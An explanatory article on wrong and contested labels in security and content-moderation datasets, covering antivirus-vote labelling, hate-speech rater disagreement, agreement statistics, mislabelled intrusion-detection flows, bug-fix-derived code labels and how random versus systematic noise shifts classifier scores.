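# Wrong and contested labels in the training data of security and moderation classifiers

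## What labels are and how they go wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as malicious or benign for a file, attack or ordinary traffic for a network connection, and hateful, offensive or normal for a social media post. Most classifiers in security and content moderation learn to do this from examples. Engineers collect many past inputs, record a class for each, called its label, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. They also use labels to test the finished classifier, by comparing its outputs with the labels of examples they held back from training.

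Some recorded labels differ from the true class. This is usually called label noise, and the noise rate is the share of examples with a wrong label. Other labels record one side of a real disagreement, and it is doubtful that those examples have a single true class. A dataset can easily contain both kinds of label.

### How a file and a post get their labels

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 3.2 million files, such as Windows programs, that people had uploaded to VirusTotal. This service runs about 70 antivirus products on each file and returns their verdicts. The researchers fetched each file's report within a day of the upload and again at least 90 days later, to give antivirus vendors time to update their products. They labeled a file "benign" if no product flagged it in the later scan, and "malicious" if at least five products with no known ties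 to each other (such as one vendor licensing another's engine) flagged it. They discarded files with one or two flags.

Each surviving file was then converted into a row of up to 2,568 numbers describing its size, headers, text strings and signatures, with the label attached. The labelling did not require an analyst to open the file. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks.

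A post gets its label from people. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and the social network Gab for posts containing words from a list that earlier hate-speech studies compiled. They removed reposts, duplicates and anything with a link, picture or video, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to label the rest. Of 621 workers who tried a pilot task, 253 went on to the main one. Three workers labeled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", and the majority vote became the final label. The three workers each chose a different class for 919 of the 20,148 posts, and the team left those posts out of its analysis. A classifier trained on only the text and the majority label has no information about whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

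Both labels are counts, one of antivirus verdicts and the other of opinions, and both teams set aside the items that the count could not settle. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, warned that dropping hard-to-label files leaves the model without examples of the border between benign and malicious. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, go further on test data, saying that researchers must not remove uncertain items from it at all. The cut-off of five products is also a choice, and *Maat* (2020) notes that researchers with different cut-offs can give the same app opposite labels.

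### Random noise, systematic noise and contested labels

A worker who means to click "normal" and hits "offensive" produces random noise: an error that is equally likely on every example, or on every example of one class. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, write the general case as a table of probabilities for each example *x*:

T(*x*) = P(recorded label is *a*, given that the true class is *b*)

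The noise is random if the table is the same for every *x*, and systematic if the table changes with *x*, so that some examples are more likely to be mislabeled because of their own characteristics. Chibane and colleagues expect random slips to be easy to fix and errors on hard cases to be much harder.

New malware is the standard example of systematic noise. EMBER2024 includes a separate set of about 6,300 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first. When the files were re-scanned 30 or more days later, enough products flagged them to justify a "malicious" label. If Joyce and colleagues had labelled files on the day of upload, they would have labelled all 6,300 benign, and the errors would have been concentrated in the malware that is hardest to detect. Even after the wait, a malicious file that every product still misses keeps its "benign" label, and nobody can count such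 files from the scans alone.

The effect of label errors depends on which wrong labels are given as well as how many. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text classifier on 2,818 machine-written messages and corrupted a fifth of the training labels in two ways. Replacing the right label with a random other option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing it with the option the model already tended to confuse with it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The second kind of error was only partly systematic, because the messages to mislabel were still chosen at random, and each figure comes from a single run. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a noise rate alone doesn't fully describe a dataset.

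Other labels are contested. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the individual votes in HateXplain and found that raters had disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the test posts with a split vote, all the votes were either "hateful" or "offensive", so the raters agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad.

Raters could also disagree because some of them were careless. HateXplain allows a partial check, because Mathew and colleagues also had raters highlight the words that justified a "hateful" or "offensive" label. Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of raters who had chosen different labels for the same post and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 in 73.1% of pairs and above 0.5 in 58.2%, and some pairs had marked exactly the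 same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for these pairs and 0.568 for pairs who agreed on the label, a difference well within chance. This is decent evidence against inattentive reading, but a rater who reads carefully and highlights the right words can still hit the wrong button. Muhumuza and colleagues also concede that three raters per post are too few to separate differing standards from mistakes.

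Two raters may label a post differently even though both read it properly, understood the instructions and chose the label they intended. There is then no error to correct, because a label is wrong only if it differs from a true class, and the post does not have one. Ransomware does have a true class, since a program either encrypts its victim's disk or does not, whatever antivirus products report. But whether an insult is offensive or hateful depends on where one draws the line, and competent people draw it in different places. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, calls such cases "human label variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

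Imagining more raters helps distinguish random errors, systematic errors and contested labels. With random errors, extra votes converge on the right answer. With systematic errors, extra votes from the same kind of source converge on the wrong answer, as 70 antivirus products did. With a contested label, the votes settle into a split, perhaps 60 to 40, that accurately describes the post. A platform may have good reasons to record the majority's answer, but doing so chooses a side in a disagreement and doesn't correct a mistake.

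Real datasets mix labeling errors with other kinds of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what raters believe the right label is from how consistently they express that belief. A split vote can come from different beliefs or from inconsistency in expressing them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a technical fault. It cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

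HateXplain also contains plain errors. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two specialists reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier's output differed from the label, and judged 335 of them problematic. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language aimed at an identity group. The specialists reviewed only these disagreements, so their count is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

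### Measuring agreement between raters

Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time, and often if one class is common. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, takes this out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say raters A and B label 100 posts. Both choose "hateful" for 15, both reject it for 70, only A chooses it for 5, and only B chooses it for 10. They agree on 85 posts, so p_o = 0.85. A used "hateful" on 20% of posts and B on 25%, so by chance they would both choose it on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of posts and both reject it on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. That makes p_e = 0.65 and κ = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57.

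Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing votes, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For the 100 posts above, it also comes to 0.57. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *HateModerate* (2023), a collection of test posts matched to 41 moderation policies, reports similar raw agreement on its hateful posts (89.64%) and its non-hateful ones (91.15%), but the alphas are 0.521 and 0.808. If the percentages measure agreement between pairs of raters, the alpha formula implies that chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 22% of the hateful posts and 46% of the non-hateful ones, so raw agreement was much further above chance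 for the non-hateful posts.

Mathew and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain and noted that this was much higher than in other hate-speech datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for the same data, and 0.75 for a set of Portuguese Instagram comments that two experts labeled as offensive or not. When Arp and colleagues measured agreement among their own reviews of security papers, they treated values above 0.8 as reliable. The higher Portuguese figure may not be due to the use of experts, since the two datasets also differ in language and number of classes.

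A low alpha also doesn't show whether a dataset's labels are wrong or contested. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, the organisers held extra guidance sessions and had raters redo their work, and agreement rose. The raters may have stopped misreading the instructions, or they may have learned to apply the organisers' judgement to contested posts. Either change would raise alpha. A high alpha doesn't prove that labels are accurate either, as the antivirus products' unanimous verdicts on those 6,300 files show.

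### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Most classifiers output a score and flag anything that scores above a decision threshold, which the operator picks. The table shows an imaginary malware classifier at two thresholds, run on 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless files. The first row follows an example from Arp and colleagues, and the second is made up for comparison.

| Threshold | Malware flagged | Malware missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed |
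|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 100 | 9,900 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 10 | 9,990 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the classifier flags, which at the low threshold is 99 of 100, or 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Only 99 of the 199 flagged items are malware, so precision is about 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and comes to 0.66. At the high threshold, recall falls to 90% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, while precision rises to 90% and F1 to 0.90.

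Precision is poor in the first row because malware is rare, and rarity is one of the things that make a classifier security-sensitive. The EMBER2024 classifier catches 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Half of its test files are malicious, so about 99% of the files it flags are malicious. With one malicious file per hundred harmless ones, the same rates would give a precision of about 49%. Rarity also hampers training. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 35 security papers and found 10 that reported too few examples of some class, often the attacks.

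The two kinds of mistake also do very different amounts of harm. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* that a missed ransomware infection can do damage several orders of magnitude greater than the cost of an analyst checking a false alarm. For port scans, in which someone probes a machine for open services, a false alarm may cost as much as a miss or more. A false alarm from a phishing filter can also block a legitimate website, and analysts who get too many alarms start to ignore them. Marwah and colleagues weigh the two kinds of mistake by adding the number of false alarms to *r* times the number of misses, where *r* is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In the table, the total is 100 + *r* for the low threshold and 10 + 10*r* for the high one. The totals are equal at *r* = 10, and above that the low threshold is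 better, although its F1 is far worse.

The main difference between these classifiers and a program that sorts holiday photos is that people try to defeat them. Malware authors rewrite files until the detections stop, and a user whose post is removed for a slur can respell it and try again. Arp and colleagues therefore ask researchers to assume an adaptive adversary who looks for weaknesses in the particular system. As attackers adapt, labels become outdated because new malicious files look less and less like last year's. An attacker may also corrupt the labels deliberately.

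### Wrong labels in training data and in test data

Every count in the table depends on knowing which files are malicious. In practice, the counts come from test labels, which can be wrong. The effect of a wrong label depends on whether it is in the training set or the test set.

A wrong training label can change the classifier, while a wrong test label changes only its score. If a classifier flags a malicious file that every antivirus product missed, a test that uses those products' verdicts as labels counts the detection as a false alarm. On a test set with 3% wrong labels, a perfect classifier scores 97%, and a worse one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

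In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test labels of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Researchers had long worried mainly about training labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one selected for checking. About half of the reviewed labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. None of the ten is a security dataset, and labels from antivirus products or hurried votes on hate speech could well be worse.

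The same split also constrains experiments. Northcutt and colleagues point out that researchers can add artificial errors to clean training data and measure the damage on a clean test set, but those errors are not the ones that occur in real life. If researchers instead use data with natural errors, the test labels are usually suspect too. Khan and Misri added artificial errors and left their test labels untouched, so the losses they report come from the classifier. Results from data with natural errors are harder to interpret. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) found real errors in the training, validation and test parts of handwriting datasets. After cleaning the data and retraining, they measured error rates up to 1.8 percentage points lower, but such an improvement can come from a better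 model, a fairer test, or both.

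## Where wrong labels come from in malware, network and code data

Security datasets are usually too large to label by hand, so engineers infer labels from evidence that is easier to collect and tends to correlate with the true class. They label files using antivirus verdicts, network traffic using the schedule of a staged attack, and source code using the history of bug fixes. Most of the resulting errors are systematic, because each kind of evidence fails on particular kinds of examples.

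### Counting antivirus verdicts

The five-flag rule behind EMBER2024 is a common type of rule, which labels a file malicious if at least *k* antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned verdicts into labels, 82 used a cut-off. Fifty set *k* = 1, so a single engine's flag was enough to label a file malicious, while 15 set it at 5 or more and two went as high as 40. Most researchers picked the number by hand and did not check it.

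The table follows a hypothetical new ransomware sample that 65 engines scan on four days. The sample is malicious throughout, so every "benign" label is an error.

| Cut-off | Day 1 (1 flag) | Day 2 (0 flags) | Day 30 (4 flags) | Day 90 (34 flags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | malicious | benign | malicious | malicious |
| *k* = 2 | benign | benign | malicious | malicious |
| *k* = 5 | benign | benign | benign | malicious |
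| *k* = 40 | benign | benign | benign | benign |

A low cut-off looks better here only because the file is malware. If one engine flags a harmless program by mistake, only the *k* = 1 row gives it the wrong label. The label also depends on the day of the scan, and 104 of the 115 papers scanned each file only once.

### Why verdicts change

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the scan date matters by having VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for 13 months. Users had first uploaded the files on 31 August 2018, and at least one engine had flagged about half of them that day. Over the 13 months, individual engines changed their verdicts 2.6 million times. About 68% of these changes belonged to brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and reversed it the next day.

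Two-thirds of all changes came after an engine update, and Zhu and colleagues consider updates the main cause. But engines update so often that some changes will follow an update that did not cause them. Another 3% seem to have arisen because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and does not update them all at once. In 15% of cases, the same version of an engine, with the same update date, gave different answers on consecutive scans, and the team had no good explanation. Version information was missing for the rest.

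These changes matter only if they push a file across the cut-off. With a cut-off of *k* = 1, 41.6% of the files switched labels at least once in the 13 months, since a glitch in any of 65 engines could relabel a file that the others passed. The share fell to 3.1% at *k* = 2 and stayed below 10% for every cut-off up to 31. It then climbed to 30% at *k* = 40 and 45% at *k* = 50, where a malicious file may have barely enough flags and can be relabelled benign if a few engines drop out.

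So the most popular cut-off in the survey was close to the worst for stability. Rescanning on three consecutive days, which exposes most one-day glitches, would have cut the share at *k* = 1 to 14.3%. Waiting for the engines to settle does not work, because only 9.4% of the files kept the same verdict from all 65 engines from day 50 to the end of the study.

Waiting does help with new malware. An engine recognises malware by its resemblance to files the vendor has already studied, so it misses a file that resembles none of them until the vendor obtains a copy and updates the engine. Zhu and colleagues saw engines improve on freshly made ransomware between the first scan and the last, about three months later. The 6,300 files in EMBER2024 that were initially missed are a more recent example. MalCleanse is a method for cleaning up the wrong "benign" labels that such misses produce.

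Waiting for labels makes the training data stale. A team that waits 90 days trains on files that are at least that old, and attackers have had time to write new ones. In the survey, the few researchers who waited at all chose periods from ten days to more than two years.

Changing verdicts also affect the finer labels analysts use to group related malware into families. Automatic tools assign a family by reconciling the names that different engines give. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* measured several such tools on a large set of Android apps and found that the families they assigned also changed over time. A company that retrains its classifier may therefore find the same app under a different family name.

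### Engines that agree because they are related

Asking for five flags instead of one is meant to protect against the mistakes of a single vendor, which works only if engines make their mistakes separately. Suppose six engines each have a 5% chance of flagging a certain harmless file. If they err independently, the chance that at least five of them flag it is

6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.0000018

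or about two in a million. If all six run the same detection software, the chance is 5%, and the higher cut-off has achieved nothing.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar group when they compared the day-by-day verdicts of every pair of engines and grouped the engines whose histories matched most closely. The group consisted of GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, any two of them had nearly identical histories on 98% of the files. A file can therefore meet a rule of "at least five engines" with verdicts from this group alone, which are close to a single verdict repeated.

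Some of these ties are public. ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and the companies behind AVG and Avast merged in 2016. Others are harder to spot from outside. One group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines, though three separate companies run them. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues required five products with no *known* ties, which is better than a plain count but cannot remove undocumented ties.

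The same team looked for engines that follow others by calculating, for each pair, how often engine B made the same verdict change within a week after engine A. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit appeared to follow almost every other engine. This is weaker evidence than the matching histories. AegisLab and F-Secure changed their verdicts more often than any other engine, and an engine that constantly changes its verdicts will often do so shortly after another one by coincidence. Two vendors may also react separately to the same new information about a file.

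### How often the antivirus labels are wrong

A stable label can still be wrong, and measuring errors requires files whose true class is known without relying on an antivirus engine. Zhu and colleagues made such files by running four known ransomware programs through two obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code without changing what it does. They ran each of the 120 resulting files in a virtual machine to confirm that it still did its damage. For comparison, they made 80 files by obfuscating two harmless programs and built 156 other harmless programs from source code without obfuscation.

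The engines made almost no mistakes on the ordinary programs, and any cut-off from about 2 to 15 flags separated those programs well from the ransomware. But about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the obfuscated harmless programs, and about a quarter (roughly 16 of 65) flagged more than 70% of them. The average obfuscated program therefore got at least 11 flags from those 16 engines alone, enough to be called malicious under most of the cut-offs in the survey.

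The team had to raise *k* to between 45 and 55 to label these files with 95% precision, and at that level the rule caught only about half of the ransomware. No single cut-off suited both kinds of harmless program. Many engines seem to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, although legitimate companies also obfuscate their software to protect it from copying, so the resulting label noise is systematic.

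Counting only reputable vendors, as ten of the surveyed papers did, doesn't help much either. Microsoft, McAfee, Symantec, Sophos and AVG were among the engines that caught most of the obfuscated ransomware but also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless files. Kaspersky classified both kinds of file well, but so did the lesser-known Jiangmin and Zillya.

A vendor's engine on VirusTotal can give a different verdict from the desktop product its customers use. Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions for 36 vendors. On average, the two versions disagreed on 25% of the ransomware made with one obfuscation tool and 29% of that made with the other. The VirusTotal versions generally caught more malware and raised more false alarms.

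These tests show clearly where the errors fall, but they don't give a noise rate for files in general, because all the malware came from four ransomware programs, all the obfuscated harmless files came from two originals, and real uploads contain a very different mix. The work on MORSE, a method for training malware classifiers on noisy labels, used a broader collection and found at least one wrong vendor label on 11.38% of its Windows files. This is not the error rate of the final labels, since one vendor's mistake may not change whether a file meets the cut-off.

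### Network traffic labelled by time and address

Intrusion detection researchers often stage attacks themselves, so they can label the traffic without asking for anyone's verdict. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used intrusion detection datasets, by connecting attacking and victim machines, simulating ordinary users, and launching attacks at planned times. Software then divided the recorded traffic into flows. A flow is roughly one exchange between two machines, summarised as about 80 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. The dataset has over 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 for attacks.

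When researchers stage attacks to create network data, they label the traffic using the attack schedule. If machine A attacks server B from 10:00 to 10:20, every flow between them in those 20 minutes gets the name of the attack. These labels can be wrong, even though the method sounds safer than a vote among antivirus products because the researchers know what they launched. The schedule records only what they tried to do, which may not match the traffic that actually crossed the network and reached the classifier.

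Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw recordings and found three ways in which the two came apart:

- **Empty connections.** Many flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. Infected machines in the botnet traffic, for instance, tried to contact their controller and were refused two times out of three.
- **Leftovers.** Two machines end a connection by each sending a closing signal, but the software ended the flow at the first signal. The last few packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.
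- **Reversed directions.** Leftovers sometimes caused the software to confuse the sender and receiver of a later flow. The labelling rule depended on direction, so some real attacks became "benign".

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports mislabelled attacks, along with duplicated and misordered packets. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and released rebuilt versions of both. Nobody had published the labelling rules, so they had to reverse-engineer them.

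Whether a refused connection should be labelled an attack is partly a matter of definition. Engelen and colleagues argue that it should not be if the detector classifies each flow alone, because nothing in the flow is malicious. A detector that examines many flows together might reasonably treat repeated refusals as a sign of infection. Engelen and colleagues therefore gave these flows a separate label, "attempted", and counted them as benign in their experiments.

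### What the corrections did to the scores

Engelen and colleagues corrected CICIDS2017 by first repairing the flows and then relabelling the empty connections. After each step they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 75% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the flow counts before and after relabelling and the F1 at each stage.

| Class | Attack flows after repair | After relabelling | F1, original | F1, repaired | F1, relabelled |
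|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP requests | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

By this standard, two-thirds of the botnet labels and 96% of the cross-site scripting labels were wrong. (Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page.) The drops across all 14 attack classes add up to about 9,100 relabelled flows out of 443,000, or 2%. The paper gives 447,362 as the number of "attempted" flows, but this is exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared in the repair step, so it is probably a mistake. The errors were concentrated in the small classes, so an overall noise rate of 2% was enough to ruin several of them.

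The overall accuracy was 0.99 at every stage and did not reflect any of this. About 80% of the flows are benign and less than 0.1% are botnet traffic, so a classifier could miss every botnet flow without visibly changing the overall accuracy.

The botnet score rose from 0.53 to 0.99 because of relabelling alone, since the flows had already been repaired. But we can't attribute the whole gain to a better classifier, because the test labels changed along with the training labels. On the original data, the random forest recognised botnet traffic partly by the presence of packets that signal a refused connection, while after relabelling it used their absence. The cross-site scripting score is also unreliable, because the test set was a quarter of only 27 flows, or about seven.

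For slow HTTP requests, the score barely moved even though two-thirds of the labels changed. Engelen and colleagues examined which inputs the classifier relied on and found that it had begun to use the time between packets, which is relevant because the attack sends a request in fragments with pauses between them. A classifier can therefore start using more relevant inputs without its score changing.

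### The same problem in other intrusion datasets

Other network datasets have labelling problems comparable to those in CICIDS2017. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 65 attack classes in seven popular datasets. They grouped similar flows, picked examples from each group, and checked them against the raw recordings. In the ToN IoT dataset, 55% of the working flows labelled as denial-of-service attacks were DNS requests, the routine lookups by which a machine finds the address of a website. The attacking machines made these lookups during the attack, so the labelling rule marked them as attack traffic. The 2018 successor to CICIDS2017 labels entire stages of its "infiltration" attack as benign.

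Reading raw traffic is slow, so Flood and colleagues also estimated label errors automatically. They compared each flow with the four most similar ones and counted its label as suspect if most of those four had a different label. The estimate was zero for about half of the classes, but it reached 57% for the shellcode class in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, and 81% for infiltration in CICIDS2017.

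This estimate is a poor guide to the true noise rate. It can be too high, because two classes may resemble each other even when every label is right. It can also be far too low. It gave 0% for the ToN IoT class in which over half of the working flows were DNS requests, and 1% for the CICIDS2017 botnet class, where Engelen and colleagues relabelled most of the flows. This is probably because a mislabelled DNS request sits among hundreds of others with the same wrong label. Random errors would be easier to detect, because their labels would differ from those around them.

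Labelling by schedule can also let a detector infer the label from the time of the traffic. Flood and colleagues reran CADE, a program designed to detect traffic from attack types absent from its training data, on the 2018 dataset. The attacks in that dataset happened in narrow time windows, and the original experiment had included each flow's timestamp as an input. With the timestamp and the original data, CADE scored an F1 between 0.87 and 1.00 on the three attacks tested. Without the timestamp, it scored 0.76 on one denial-of-service attack, 0.12 on password guessing and 0.05 on infiltration.

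Flood and colleagues then repeated the test without timestamps on a corrected version of the dataset. The scores for denial of service and infiltration rose to almost 1, while the score for password guessing fell to 0. The corrections affected both the labels and how the flows were summarised, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the labels. Still, swings this large could easily reverse a published comparison between two detectors.

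Few researchers seem to have noticed these problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the seven datasets. They found that almost all the papers relied on mislabelled or unclear data, and that very few of the research teams had looked at the raw recordings.

### Code labelled from bug fixes

A vulnerability detector reads source code, often one function at a time, and predicts whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Its training labels usually come from commits that fix known security flaws. A commit is a record of every line added or removed in a change. Dataset builders label the earlier version of each function changed by a fixing commit as "vulnerable" and treat the repaired version and the unchanged functions as safe.

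A commit that fixes a vulnerability can also change functions that were not vulnerable. For example, a commit might add a missing length check to a function that reads network messages, pass the new limit through two functions that call it, and tidy up a fourth function nearby. The labelling rule would record all four functions as vulnerable, although only the first had the flaw.

These errors are systematic, because they depend on how programmers organise their work. A function that is called often, or that sits in a frequently edited file, is more likely to be changed in a commit that fixes a security flaw elsewhere. A classifier might then learn to recognise frequently called or edited code rather than vulnerable code. Restricting the dataset to commits that change a single function would remove many of these errors, but it would also remove flaws whose repair spans several functions.

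Flawed functions mislabeled as safe are harder to find. A function counts as safe if nobody has reported a flaw in it, just as a file counts as benign if no antivirus product has flagged it. The label is probably more reliable for old, heavily inspected code than for obscure code. A repaired function may also contain a second flaw that the fix did not address.

Auditing these labels requires someone who can read each function and the change that repaired it, and sometimes that person also needs to see the code that calls the function. For example, a function that copies a message without checking its length is dangerous if its callers pass along whatever arrives from the network, but harmless if they all check the length first. Two competent reviewers who see only the function could reasonably label it differently.

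## What a classifier learns from wrong labels

A classifier is trained to match the recorded labels, so it also learns the labeller's mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends mostly on whether they are random or systematic. For random mistakes, a short calculation gives the answer.

### The formula for random errors

Suppose a classifier scores each item by estimating the probability that the item is bad. Let *x* be the information it receives about the item, such as the row of numbers that describes a file, and let *p*(*x*) be the true share of bad items among all items with that description. This share can be anywhere between 0 and 1, because a malicious file and a harmless one may have nearly the same row of numbers. Let *a* be the chance that a bad item gets the label "good", and *b* the chance that a good item gets the label "bad".

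An item can end up with the label "bad" in two ways. Either it is bad and the labeller gets it right, which has probability (1 − *a*)*p*(*x*), or it is good and the labeller gets it wrong, which has probability *b*(1 − *p*(*x*)). Adding the two gives the share of "bad" labels among items that look like *x*:

q(*x*) = (1 − *a*)*p*(*x*) + *b*(1 − *p*(*x*)) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*(*x*) + *b*

Common training methods push a classifier's score towards the share of "bad" labels among similar examples. With enough data, the score therefore approaches q(*x*), not *p*(*x*). *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves this relation for two classes. The table shows the resulting scores for four combinations of error rates.

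| True probability of being bad | No errors | *a* = *b* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 72% | 92% |

### Equal error rates

If *a* and *b* both equal some rate τ, subtracting 0.5 from each side of the formula gives

q(*x*) − 0.5 = (1 − 2τ)(*p*(*x*) − 0.5)

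As *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) points out, the factor 1 − 2τ is positive whenever τ is below 0.5, so the two sides have the same sign. Every item more likely bad than good still scores above 50%, and every other item scores below it. A classifier that flags items at 50% would therefore make the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

The scores do move closer to 50%. With error rates of 20%, they all lie between 20% and 80%, so an operator who flags only items that score above 90% would flag nothing. Khan and Misri measured this loss of confidence in their text classifier, which chooses among several options. When they trained it on its original labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, and the gap grew to 12.3 points at 20% and 24.3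 points at 40%. Some of this loss may come from their training program, which also adjusts the model's confidence using a slice of the training data that contained wrong labels too.

### One-sided errors

Missed malware gives mostly one-sided errors, because malicious files get the label "benign" much more often than the reverse. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, the learned score is 0.8*p*(*x*). A file reaches a score of 50% only if *p*(*x*) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so it has to be 62.5% likely to be malicious before the classifier flags it. More generally, a classifier that flags at a score of *t* flags the items for which

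*p*(*x*) ≥ (*t* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the probability of being malicious that a file needs to be flagged rises to 83% at *a* = 0.4 and 100% at *a* = 0.5. When *a* is higher than 0.5, the classifier doesn't flag even a file that is certain to be malicious. If the errors all run the other way, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.2, the classifier flags a file that is only 37.5% likely to be malicious.

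An operator can undo the damage by moving the threshold to the score given to an item whose true probability is exactly 50%. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) derives that score. In the notation used here, it is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, or 40% when *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0. In that case, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% restores the decisions of a classifier trained on perfect labels. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same observation about any noise that does not depend on an item's features.

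This works because random errors don't change the ranking as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, so an item with a higher *p*(*x*) still gets a higher score. At exactly 1 the labels have no relation to the true classes, and above 1 the ranking reverses. When the sum is below 1, the operator doesn't need to know *a* and *b*, and can choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on a set of files with trustworthy labels.

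Random errors can do little harm even when a large share of the labels in one class is wrong. If a training set has 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, and 1% of the harmless ones are randomly labelled "malicious", half of all the "malicious" labels are wrong. But the classifier's decision boundary moves only from a 50% to a 49.5% probability that a file is malicious, because the 100 errors are scattered among 9,900 correctly labelled harmless files, so each error has about 99 harmless files with the right label near it.

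All of this assumes enough data to learn q(*x*) accurately. Noise shrinks the difference in score between good and bad items to 1 − *a* − *b* times its original size, so a classifier needs more examples to tell them apart, and errors appear first among items near the boundary. Khan and Misri found that the correct decisions that noise turned into errors were mainly those in which their model had been least confident.

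### Why systematic errors are worse

With systematic noise, *a* and *b* are different for different items. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives the general formula for any number of classes. For two, it is the formula above with *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) in place of the constants:

q(*x*) = (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))*p*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)

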